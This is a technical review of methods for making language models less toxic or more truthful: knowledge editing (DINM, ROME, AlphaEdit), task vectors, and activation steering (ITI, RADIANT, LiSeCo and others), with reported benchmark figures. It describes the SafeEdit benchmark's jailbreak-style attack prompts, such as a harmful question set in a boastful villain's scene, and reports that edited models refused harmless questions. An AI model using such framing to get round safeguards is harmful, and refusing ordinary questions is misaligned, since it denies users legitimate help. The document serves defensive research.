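Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, use the difference between a safe and an unsafe reply instead of the subject. They use "toxicity" mainly to mean compliance with harmful requests, which is broader than the rude language that Perspective measures. Their method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), needs one harmful request, a safe and an unsafe reply to it, and one ordinary question.

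The program first runs the model on both replies and measures the distance between their hidden states at every layer. It selects the layer with the largest distance as the toxic layer. In Mistral-7B-v0.1, this was the last of the 32 layers for all 1,350 test requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was the 29th for 1,147 of them and the 30th or 32nd for the rest. The residual stream tends to grow as each layer adds to it, so the largest absolute distance may be near the end even if toxicity is not concentrated there.

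Next, the program trains the output matrix of that layer's feed-forward block, the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, and freezes everything else. It takes 10 gradient steps on the loss

L = 0.1 · Lₑ + L_c

Lₑ is the usual fine-tuning loss for the safe reply. L_c is the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions on the ordinary question, so it penalises changes to those predictions. DINM therefore has no closed-form solution like ROME's. It essentially fine-tunes one matrix on one example, with a penalty for side effects.

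Finally, DINM appends text to every user's query, during the edit and afterwards, instructing the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

Wang and colleagues wrote a benchmark called SafeEdit, which combines 540 harmful questions from nine categories with 48 attack prompts. An attack prompt may put a question about where to sell stolen art into a scene with a boastful villain. For each test request, they edited a fresh copy of the model and then tried four variations: the question without an attack prompt, the same question with a new attack prompt, a new question with the same attack prompt, and a new question with a new attack prompt. A classifier that was about 97% accurate on labelled examples judged the replies. The average share of safe replies over the four variations, called defence generalisation, rose after editing from 43.51% to 86.74% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from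 47.30% to 96.84% on Mistral-7B-v0.1. Editing with a request from one harmful category also protected against the others.

After editing with DINM, Mistral's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.24 to 47.53, and its summarisation score, which counts words shared with a reference summary, fell from 16.43 to 13.01. Llama-2's scores fell less. Some edited models refused harmless questions, such as which city the International Criminal Court is in. DINM also made the models repeat themselves. One sample reply from Mistral repeats over and over that manipulating the stock market is illegal and unethical, and the classifier counts this reply as safe.

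These side-effect scores come from a single edit. In a separate test with three editing examples, Mistral scored 44.56, 47.53 and 36.56 on question answering, and its summarisation score ranged from 12.15 to 20.33. The main results therefore reflect the smallest of the three losses on question answering, and a developer who picked another example could see a much larger drop.

### How much of DINM's effect comes from the edit?

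Wang and colleagues also tested the edit and the instruction each on its own. The defence figures in the two middle columns below are averages of the four scores they report.

| Measure | Original model | Instruction only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, defence generalisation | 43.51% | 65.3% | 77.7% | 86.74% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, new question and new attack | 21.15% | 55.33% | 52.17% | 77.54% |
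| Mistral-7B-v0.1, defence generalisation | 47.30% | 74.3% | 75.7% | 96.84% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, new question and new attack | 48.70% | 74.81% | 60.60% | 93.59% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, question answering | 51.24 | 40.82 | 50.63 | 47.53 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, summarisation | 16.43 | 13.25 | 17.61 | 13.01 |

On Mistral, the short instruction was almost as effective as the edit. When both the question and the attack prompt were new, the instruction was more effective than the edit on both models. The edit alone generalised well to new questions inside the attack prompt it was trained on (95.40% safe replies on Mistral), but much less well to new attack prompts (63.76% with the same question). The edit may therefore have trained the model to detect the attack prompt more than the harm. Combining the two clearly worked better than either alone, so the edit does contribute.

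The instruction also seems to cause most of the side effects. Without it, Mistral kept nearly all of its question-answering performance and improved slightly at summarisation. A more explicit safety instruction raised the defence scores further but also reduced Mistral's general performance further. Removing the drift penalty made little difference to the defence scores or general performance.

The choice of layer mattered on Mistral. With the instruction in place, editing the selected layer, 32, gave safe replies in 96.55% of cases, compared with 67.88% for layer 1, 76.73% for layer 15 and 77.57% for layer 31. These averages include the request used for the edit. The instruction without any edit reached 71.64% on the same measure, so editing layer 15 or 31 helped only a little, and editing layer 1 made safe replies less frequent. It is odd that editing layer 31 worked so much less well than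 editing layer 32, and the test does not show why.

### DINM against SFT and DPO

To compare DINM with ordinary training by SFT and DPO, Wang and colleagues used a separate test set that had no overlap with the training data or DINM's editing examples. The defence score here averages only two variations, the bare question and the new question with a new attack prompt. The DINM figures are averages over three edits.

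| Model | Method | Defence | Question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 65.93% | 55.15 | 22.29 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SFT | 81.30% | 54.63 | 24.05 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | DPO | 84.20% | 50.14 | 24.09 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | DINM | 92.20% | 51.62 | 19.75 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Original | 47.96% | 51.24 | 16.43 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | SFT | 87.53% | 10.25 | 20.59 |
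| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | DPO | 93.70% | 6.12 | 17.48 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | DINM | 97.12% | 42.88 | 15.16 |

DINM has the best defence score on both models. The appendix gives its score on Llama-2 as 88.23% instead of 92.20%, which would still put it ahead of DPO, though by less. Question answering collapsed in the fine-tuned Mistral models, which favours editing, but the models may simply have learned to refuse, since Wang and colleagues describe the SFT data as attack prompts paired with safe replies and mention no ordinary questions. On Llama-2, SFT preserved general abilities better than DINM did. SFT and DPO also apparently ran without the appended instruction, which the ablation shows to be a considerable help. The comparison supports the claim that a single example can have a large effect, but it does not show that editing beats well-prepared fine-tuning.

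Wang and colleagues also hypothesise that SFT and DPO leave the toxic weights in place and route activations around them, whereas DINM changes the weights themselves. They trained a toxicity probe and found that DINM reduced the toxicity of the selected matrix in Mistral by 2.72%, while SFT and DPO left it almost unchanged. SFT and DPO shifted the activations flowing into this matrix, but DINM could not do so for a given text because it changes only the matrix itself, which is at the end of the block. The 2.72% reduction is small next to the change in behaviour.

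### Subtracting a toxicity task vector

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, takes a different route. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text, so that it becomes more toxic, and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The difference is the task vector:

τ = θ_toxic − θ_original

The developer then moves the original model in the opposite direction, θ_new = θ_original − ατ, and chooses the factor α by testing. If fine-tuning on insults raised the probability of "idiot" in the bus prompt, subtracting the change should lower it. This often holds for small changes, but it isn't guaranteed because neural networks are not linear.

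After the subtraction, 1.8% of GPT-2 Medium's outputs were toxic, compared with 4.2% after adding a random vector as a control. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.9, against 18.5 for the control. For GPT-2 Small, the toxicity rates were 2.5% and 3.2%, and perplexity did not differ. The method worked better on larger models in these experiments.

Task vectors count as model editing only in a loose sense, since they change all the weights that fine-tuning changed and require a full training run. A copy of the model trained on toxic web comments also learns informal English and short sentences, so subtracting its whole task vector removes some of that too. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity effectively in Llama-2-7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's method compares the toxic vector with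 the task vectors of seven other fine-tuned models, trained for example on physics books and Roman novels. It removes what they have in common from the toxic vector and subtracts only the rest from the model. This reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

A related method, Ext-Sub, trains one copy of a model on helpful instructions and another on toxic ones to separate toxicity from general ability. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised defence generalisation to only 58.92% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 53.12% on Mistral-7B-v0.1, well below DINM. Ext-Sub was designed to suppress toxic text, so attack prompts are a hard test for it.

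### Collapse after one edit or many

A single edit can severely damage a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) used ROME to make single edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and found some that pushed perplexity above 1,000 in all three models tested, including Llama-2-7B. The worst of the edited models were also severely impaired on other tasks. Part of the problem was that ROME's code computed its keys inconsistently, and later studies use a corrected version called R-ROME. The inconsistency could matter because ROME's formula divides by kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive if both k's are the same key but can come close to zero if they differ, making the change to the model enormous.

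Damage also builds up more slowly over many edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited facts in GPT-J one after another and found that facts about neighbouring subjects deteriorated continuously with both ROME and MEMIT. ROME forgot almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT and was more prone to single edits that disabled the model, but MEMIT's edits succeeded less often. The two-dimensional example shows on a small scale how both neighbouring facts and earlier edits deteriorate. Each edit moves every key that overlaps with it, including those of earlier edits, and the errors add up.

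How much this matters depends on the aim. A developer who uses DINM to make a model less toxic may need only one edit, although Wang and colleagues leave repeated edits to future work. One who makes a model more truthful by correcting one misconception at a time would need hundreds of edits to cover TruthfulQA alone.

### Ripple effects on related facts

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and include it in a list of Parisian landmarks. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. ROME does not produce them reliably, because the edit takes effect when the model processes the name "Space Needle", which a question about Parisian landmarks does not contain. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the associations are directional, so the reversed fact needs a separate edit. Similarly, a model edited to say that cracking one's knuckles does not cause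 arthritis might still list knuckle cracking among the causes of arthritis.

An edit can also change facts it should leave alone. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, to test ROME. Its specificity score measures how often an edited model still gives the right answer for subjects similar to the edited one. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this score fell from 89.48% to 51.56% in Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits with MEMIT.

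### Lower scores under realistic testing

Most of the high success rates reported for model editing come from tests that help the model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions a model had answered wrongly, edited the correct answers into it one at a time, and had another language model judge its replies. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% in conventional tests.

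Yang and colleagues trace most of the gap to two testing practices. The first, teacher forcing, feeds the model the right answer token by token, whereas in real use the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. If the model gets the first of four tokens wrong, the test supplies the right one, and the model may then get the other three right and score 75%. The second practice is to cut off the reply at the length of the right answer, which hides any nonsense that comes afterwards. The tests also use the same wording as the edit and give credit for partly correct answers.

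| Method and model | Conventional test | Realistic test | Realistic test, paraphrased question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% |

The 38.5% average understates how well ROME and MEMIT did because it includes GRACE and WISE, two methods that store new facts in added components. GRACE and WISE scored 1.2% and 21.6% because they often followed the right answer with wrong information. ROME and MEMIT still failed on at least three in ten questions. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 61.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, slightly more than ROME. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%.

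The model writes its replies freely in DINM's evaluation, so teacher forcing does not affect the results. However, the classifier checks only for harm, so a reply that repeats the same refusal ten times still passes.

### AlphaEdit and its successors

AlphaEdit tries to prevent the damage by allowing only changes that leave a set of known keys alone. Fang and colleagues collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. They then compute a projection P onto the directions that these keys do not use, which form the null space of K₀. Replacing the change D by DP gives

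(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀

because PK₀ is zero. The edited matrix returns exactly what it returned before for every protected key, whatever D is. MEMIT only weighs the old keys against the new ones, so a strong enough edit can override them. With repeated edits, AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the keys of earlier ones.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the developer wants to protect (0.6, 0.8). The only direction perpendicular to this key is (0.8, −0.6). An exact edit in this direction sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, but it moves the unprotected key (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.25). If the developer wanted to protect (0, 1) too, the two protected keys would span the whole plane and no edit would be possible.

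Real models come close to this situation. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 numbers, far fewer than the 100,000 protected facts, so the facts' keys together use nearly every direction. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the protected keys use it very little (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01). This makes the guarantee approximate, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that a finite sample of keys cannot represent everything the model knows.

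The approximation works well for a while. After 2,000 successive edits on CounterFact, 98.90% of AlphaEdit's edits in Llama-3-8B succeeded, compared with 65.65% for MEMIT and 64.40% for ROME. Its specificity was 67.88%, well above MEMIT's 51.56% but still more than 20 points below the unedited model's.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these success rates in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and then continued to 10,000 edits. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

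| Model | No edit | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.20% | 97.45% | 48.24% | 47.51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.80% | 99.25% | 49.02% | 69.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.10% | 99.50% | 49.22% | 48.48% |
| GPT-J | 15.70% | 99.80% | 48.28% | 97.83% |

A model with scrambled probabilities would score about 50% on such a comparison, so all four models were close to chance at 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan cannot say whether GPT-J's recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The model also became worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous, with a sharp decline after about 5,000 edits. Heavy editing can therefore damage safety training, as fine-tuning can.

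Results also depend on the model's design. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B (99.80% after 2,000 edits) but failed on Gemma-2-2B (45.25%). Gemma-2 rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream, which may break AlphaEdit's assumption that a change to the matrix carries over proportionally. AlphaEdit also scored only 48.85% on Phi-3, but the unedited model already scored 46.35%, so that test is weak evidence about the edit itself.

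The edited models also wrote incoherent text, even where their probability-based scores matched those of Fang and colleagues. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the text-generation code, but replacing that code fixed only the unedited models' output. They leave open whether the edits or another fault made the edited models' text incoherent. *HiEdit* (2026) shows similarly incoherent text from Llama-3-8B after long series of edits. When asked which river the King Harry Ferry crosses, the model edited with AlphaEdit begins with "Carrick Roads is" and then keeps repeating "Carr".

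The choice of protected text can determine whether the method works. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit was stable on Llama-3 and OLMo-2 with either of two text samples. On Qwen3, mathematics and programming scores fell to near zero with the usual Wikipedia sample but stayed close to their original level with the other. Encyclopedia articles contain little code, so a projection estimated from them may allow edits along directions that the model needs for programming. A developer who edits for politeness would also need to consider which abilities the sample represents.

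Several methods address the gradual leak into protected knowledge. *BetaEdit* (2026) limits the leak directly and adds a stronger safeguard for earlier edits. With that safeguard, all the editing methods it tested remained effective through 10,000 edits on GPT-J and Llama-3. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) replaces the strict projection with a softer penalty that takes less computation to update over a long series of edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) constrains the length of vectors. Over about 20,000 single-fact edits, its success rate was on average 11.5 percentage points higher than that of the strongest competing method. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) normalises each update using statistics from earlier ones and reports better results than AlphaEdit after 17,000 to 20,000 edits.

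These results suggest that collapse after a few thousand edits was a flaw of particular methods and that developers can postpone it considerably. But the tests covered only edits to facts, mostly from CounterFact and zsRE. They do not show whether a null-space projection would preserve a model's other abilities during an edit like DINM's, where the unwanted behaviour may share many directions with ordinary conversation.

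## How does activation intervention work?

Unlike fine-tuning and model editing, activation intervention leaves the model's weights unchanged. Its methods differ mainly in how far they move an activation and whether they first check that it needs moving.

### The premise

All these methods assume that the model already represents the desired property internally. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the model already has the information needed to produce a better sentence, and the intervention only has to bring it out. Most methods also assume that the property corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space.

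Researchers check the second assumption with probes. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) trained a linear probe on each layer of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B to predict a separate classifier's score for a text. The probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. But a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it to compute the next word. Steering tests this more directly by showing whether moving the activations along the direction changes the text.

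The premise also implies that steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. It may help a model say that knuckle cracking doesn't cause arthritis, but only if the model has already learned this.

### The steering vector

To build a steering vector, the developer runs the model on a set of wanted and a set of unwanted texts and records the activations at some layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

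v = mean(wanted) − mean(unwanted)

During generation, the program replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the wanted activations average (2, 1) while the unwanted ones average (0, 1). The difference between these averages is v = (2, 0). With α = 1, adding αv moves an unwanted activation from (0.2, 1) to (2.2, 1), close to the wanted average. The second number does not change because its average is the same in both groups.

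But the update shifts harmless activations by the same amount. One at (1.8, 1), which was already near the wanted average, moves to (3.8, 1), far from both groups. The later layers may never have received such an input in training, so their response is hard to predict. Halving α still moves the harmless activation too far, to (2.8, 1), and moves the unwanted one only to (1.2, 1). If most prompts are harmless, most of the shifts are unnecessary. Gating the shift with a probe is meant to avoid them.

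There are other ways to find a direction besides the difference in means. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) uses five methods, including logistic regression and principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. It scales each vector to length 1, so the steering strength alone determines the size of the shift. In the example, v would become (1, 0), and α = 2 would produce the same shift as before.

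A classifier's direction can differ from the difference in means. Suppose the two groups in the example are bell-shaped, and within each group both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). This direction separates the groups better because it uses the second number to cancel some of the noise in the first. But adding it to an activation also changes the second number, whose average is the same in both groups, so the best direction for detecting a property is not always the best one for steering.

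### Fixed addition: ActAdd and CAA

ActAdd (activation addition), which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one pair of prompts, such as "hate" and "love". It runs the model on both, subtracts the activations for "hate" from those for "love", and adds the difference to the model's activations while it generates text. Because the difference contains everything that distinguishes the two prompts, it may bring in unwanted associations with "love", such as romance and song lyrics, as well as friendliness.

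Contrastive activation addition (CAA), by Nina Rimsky and colleagues, averages such differences over a dataset of pairs, so that incidental differences tend to cancel out. This average equals the difference between the two group means, so CAA's vector is the v defined above. Pairing still helps because it makes the wanted and unwanted texts similar in subject and wording.

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) show in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* that these and several other methods are variants of one formula, which adds a fixed vector, multiplied by a strength, to the model's activations. They object that the strength has no natural upper limit and that a value suited to one model or layer may not suit another. The developer also has to search for the layer at which to intervene.

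### Inference-time intervention

Kenneth Li and colleagues designed inference-time intervention (ITI) to make answers more truthful. It acts on attention heads. The developer trains a linear probe on each head's 128 numbers to distinguish true answers from false ones and selects the heads that matter most for the task. During generation, the program shifts the output of each selected head:

a′ = a + α σ u

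Here u is a direction of length 1, either the probe's weight vector or the difference in means, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along u. With α = 5, the intervention shifts a head's activations by 1 if their standard deviation is 0.2, and by 10 if it is 2. The same α therefore has a comparable effect on heads whose activations differ in scale.

ITI shifts a head's activations by the same amount for every input, so it can overshoot just as the simple update does. Nguyen and colleagues point out another problem with shifting heads in different layers. A shift in layer 10 changes what all later layers receive. A head in layer 14 then has different activations from those the developer used to compute its direction, so the direction may no longer fit.

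### RADIANT's probes

Nguyen and colleagues designed RADIANT to avoid both problems. It edits heads in a single layer, and only if the layer's probes flag the content as undesirable.

They train a logistic probe on every head, with a loss that weights the two kinds of error differently:

FPR + w · FNR

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of desirable texts that the probe flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of undesirable texts that it misses. Gradient descent cannot handle error counts because they change in jumps, so the loss uses the probe's predicted probabilities instead. With a larger w, the probe misses less undesirable text but flags more desirable text. Nguyen and colleagues report the following average error rates for Llama-7B on TruthfulQA.

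| Weight w | Desirable texts flagged | Undesirable texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 5% |
| 2.5 | 78% | 0% |
| 3.0 | 97% | 0% |

A layer then counts as flagged if at least τ of its heads flag the activation. Nguyen and colleagues choose the τ that misses the least undesirable content, and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest false positives. They intervene at the layer where this detection works best. In Llama-7B, error rates were lowest around layers 11 to 14. The method selected layer 18 in Qwen2-7B-Instruct and layer 25 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

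RADIANT generally uses w = 2.5, where the average probe flags 78% of the desirable texts. The vote is unlikely to correct this. If the 78% holds for the 32 heads of the chosen layer, and 11 votes are enough, as in one of the paper's plots, the layer must flag at least two thirds of the desirable texts. RADIANT therefore probably edits most true answers on TruthfulQA as well as the false ones, so its gate is not very selective there. The gate could be more selective for toxicity, because toxic language may be easier to tell apart from harmless text than a popular error is from the truth.

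### RADIANT's map and its probability constraint

When a layer is flagged, RADIANT edits those of its heads whose own probes raised the alarm. It applies an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by a shift:

a′ = Ga + g

Unlike ITI's shift, this change depends on the activation itself. To compute G and g, Nguyen and colleagues treat the flagged activations of a head as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. They look for a new mean μ and covariance Σ that

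minimise ‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖Σ^½ − Σ₀^½‖² subject to b + θᵀμ + Γ √(θᵀΣθ) ≤ 0.

The formula's objective penalises changes to the mean and spread of the activations, because a smaller change preserves more of the text's meaning. The probe has weights θ and bias b, and it flags an activation a if b + θᵀa is at least zero. The constraint is that the probe may flag at most a share γ of the activations after the edit. Γ is the number of standard deviations the mean must lie beyond the probe's boundary to meet this constraint. For a γ of 5%, Γ is 1.645.

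A case with one dimension shows what the constraint requires. Let the probe flag positive numbers, so that the boundary is 0, and let the flagged activations have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the edit keeps the spread at 0.5, the constraint becomes

μ + 1.645 × 0.5 ≤ 0

and the mean has to move from 1 to about −0.82. Every activation shifts by −1.82. One at 0.2 ends up at −1.62, well inside the desirable region. One at 2.0 ends up at 0.18, among the 5% that the probe still flags.

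If the spread could change freely, moving every activation to 0 would be a smaller edit than the shift, with an average squared change of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 instead of 1.82², or about 3.3. But all activations would then be identical, so the head would no longer carry any information about the text along this dimension. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the edited activations to spread at least as widely as the desirable ones. If the desirable activations also have a standard deviation of 0.5, the solution is again a mean of −0.82.

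In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tune Γ directly, trying values from 5 to 20 and mostly using 15. In the one-dimensional case, the mean would have to move to −7.5 when Γ is 15. For a true Gaussian, this corresponds to a tolerance of less than one in 10⁵⁰, which is stricter than any realistic guarantee would need to be. In practice, Γ acts as a steering strength, and the edits are much larger than a 5% tolerance would require. The guarantee also covers only the probe's output on the edited activations, so the text may still be false or toxic.

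The map seems to matter more than the choice of heads. In Llama-7B, Nguyen and colleagues got a True\*Info score of 36.66% when they applied the map to the heads that ITI selects, but only 26.88% when they applied ITI's shift to RADIANT's heads.

### Matching distributions: AcT

RADIANT moves the unwanted activations just far enough to satisfy a probe. Activation transport (AcT), the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, instead tries to give them the same distribution as the wanted ones. It applies a separate map to each number in the activation:

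T(a) = ωa + β

To fit the map, the program records the values of that number on unwanted and wanted texts and sorts both lists. It pairs the smallest value in one list with the smallest in the other, and so on upwards. In one dimension, this pairing is the optimal transport plan, the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other. The program then fits ω and β to the pairs by least squares, which gives

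ω = Σãb̃ / Σã²

where ã and b̃ are the paired unwanted and wanted values minus their respective means. The paper prints Σb̃² in the denominator, apparently by mistake.

Suppose the unwanted values are 0, 1 and 2 and the wanted ones are 3, 3.5 and 4. Then ω = 0.5 and β = 3, so the map sends the unwanted values to the wanted ones. Adding the difference in means, 2.5, would give 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, two of which are outside the wanted range. The printed formula would give ω = 2 and widen the spread. If both groups have the same spread, ω is 1 and AcT is the same as adding the difference in means. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences differ in Gemma-2-2B.

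The steering strength λ blends the old and new values, (1 − λ)a + λT(a), and runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the full map. This fixed range makes λ easier to interpret than a multiplier without a limit. Because changes to one layer affect the next, AcT fits the maps one layer at a time, running the model with all the earlier maps in place before fitting the next layer's. Rodríguez and colleagues found this more effective than fitting all layers at once.

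AcT has no probe, but when it is used to suppress a property, it moves only values within the range observed on unwanted texts. In the earlier two-number example, if the unwanted activations had first numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the harmless one at 1.8 would not move. Where wanted and unwanted values overlap, however, AcT moves both. It also treats each number separately, so it cannot correct differences in how the numbers vary together. One version of MiMiC, a 2024 method by Shashwat Singh and colleagues, matches the full covariance as well as the mean.

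### The smallest sufficient shift: LiSeCo

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering, which pushes activations in a helpful direction, from control, which guarantees that they end up in a chosen region. Their method, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), checks each activation against a linear probe. If the score is already within the permitted range, the method does nothing. If it is too high, the program adds the shortest vector that brings it down to the limit:

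shift = (c − wᵀh) / ‖w‖² · w

Here w is the probe's weight vector and c is the limit on the score. For a logistic probe and a maximum probability p, c is ln(p/(1 − p)).

In the two-number example, let w = (−1, 0) and c = −1, which corresponds to a maximum probability of about 0.27. An activation then passes if its first number is at least 1. The unwanted activation (0.2, 1) scores −0.2, so the program adds (0.8, 0) and moves it to (1, 1). The harmless activation (1.8, 1) scores −1.8 and does not change. LiSeCo therefore avoids overshooting in this example, but it leaves the corrected activation on the boundary, halfway between the two averages, so a developer who wants a safety margin has to set a stricter limit.

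The range can also have a lower limit, so the method can raise or reduce a property. LiSeCo repeats the check at every chosen layer. Cheng and Amo Alonso find the smallest change for each layer separately, because finding the smallest total change across all layers would require backpropagation for each token.

Cheng and Amo Alonso's guarantee applies to each individual activation and, unlike RADIANT's, doesn't depend on a bell-shaped distribution. But both guarantees are about a probe's score, and Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that extending theirs to the text requires strict assumptions. If the probe misjudges an activation, their method can satisfy the constraint and still miss the toxicity.

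### A gate for any steering method

RADIANT and LiSeCo each combine a particular gate with a particular change. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the two. Their method, DSAS, adds a gate to an existing steering map T:

h′ = (1 − g) · h + g · T(h)

The gate g is a probability that the program computes for each token and layer. If T adds (2, 0), a gate of 0.95 moves the unwanted activation from (0.2, 1) to (2.1, 1), and a gate of 0.05 moves the harmless one from (1.8, 1) to (1.9, 1).

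The gate is a logistic probe, which the developer trains on unwanted texts and a control set of texts that steering should leave alone. If the goal is to make a model more polite in general, the developer can use the wanted texts as the control set. If the goal is to make it refuse harmful requests, the wanted texts are refusals, and the control set should contain a broad range of ordinary text. Otherwise the model might refuse ordinary requests too.

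The training data have toxicity labels for whole texts, but not for individual words. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average activation of each text, although they later apply it to single tokens. They also train it on activations from the model without steering, but during generation, steering at earlier layers may already have corrected the activation. They argue that this does little harm, because an activation that no longer looks unwanted to the probe gets a lower gate value and is steered less.

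A probe that cannot tell the two sets apart causes more trouble, because its output stays near 0.5 and every token receives about half of the intervention. The developer can leave out layers with such probes. The developer can also train the gate and the steering map together, but this needs a penalty for changing the control texts. Without the penalty, the gate values rose to almost 1 for everything, and the method steered indiscriminately again.

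Earlier gated methods are less flexible. CAST turns the intervention on or off depending on how closely the activation's direction matches a reference vector. MERA scales the shift by the activation's distance from a classifier's boundary, which suits ITI-like shifts but not maps such as AcT. AlphaSteer learns a transformation under a null-space constraint, which AlphaEdit applies to weights. According to Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, AlphaSteer has so many parameters that it tends to overfit when data are scarce.

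### Learned interventions: ReFT, LoFiT and FLORAIN

Developers can also train the intervention by gradient descent. The original weights stay frozen, as in LoRA, but the trained parameters act on activations.

ReFT (representation fine-tuning), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024), changes an activation only within a small subspace. Its main version computes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R has a few rows, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. Rh gives the activation's current coordinates along these directions, and Wh + b gives the new ones. The formula replaces the old coordinates and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. In the two-number example, take R = (1, 0), W = 0 and b = 2. Both (0.2, 1) and (1.8, 1) then move to (2, 1), because the method sets the first number instead of adding to it. Training fits R, W and b to example responses, much as supervised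 fine-tuning fits the model's weights. Cheng and Amo Alonso note that ReFT edits only the prompt's activations, not those computed while the model generates the answer.

LoFiT, by Fangcong Yin and colleagues (2024), is closer to ITI. It selects the attention heads that matter most for a task and adds a vector to each, but it learns these vectors by gradient descent instead of computing them from a probe or a difference in means, so Nguyen and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. LoFiT and ReFT both need training, as fine-tuning does, but as with steering, a developer can remove the intervention and get the original model back.

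FLORAIN, by Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, needs no probe. It applies one map to all the heads of a layer:

f(a) = a + L(a)Rᵀa + s

R is a thin matrix and s is a fixed shift. L(a) is another thin matrix, whose entries depend on the activation and stay between −1 and 1. The map can therefore change different activations differently without first classifying them.

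For each training question, Jiang and colleagues describe the region of good answers as an ellipsoid in activation space. The loss is zero if the edited activation lies inside the ellipsoid and grows with the square of its distance beyond the edge. Suppose the region is a circle of radius 0.5 around (2, 1). The harmless activation at (1.8, 1) has zero loss if the map leaves it there. The unwanted activation at (0.2, 1) is 1.8 from the centre, so its loss without an edit is (1.8 − 0.5)² = 1.69. The training data include good and bad answers, so the map can learn to move the activations of bad answers and leave those of good answers in place, which would have an effect similar to gating.

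The ellipsoids are rough estimates because an activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers and TruthfulQA offers fewer than ten answers per question. Jiang and colleagues compensate by using the same shape for all questions and moving each centre further from the bad answers. They train on recorded activations, so gradients pass only through the small map. ReFT and LoFiT train on the model's output, which requires gradients through the language model.

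### Concept vectors from Recursive Feature Machines

*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) again adds fixed vectors to the activations, but finds them with a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a nonlinear classifier that learns which directions in activation space matter for a concept. *Science* published a later version of the work in February 2026.

The developer labels a set of prompts, as few as 64, according to whether they contain the concept. For each layer, the program fits a classifier that compares a new activation x with each training activation z by the similarity

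K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

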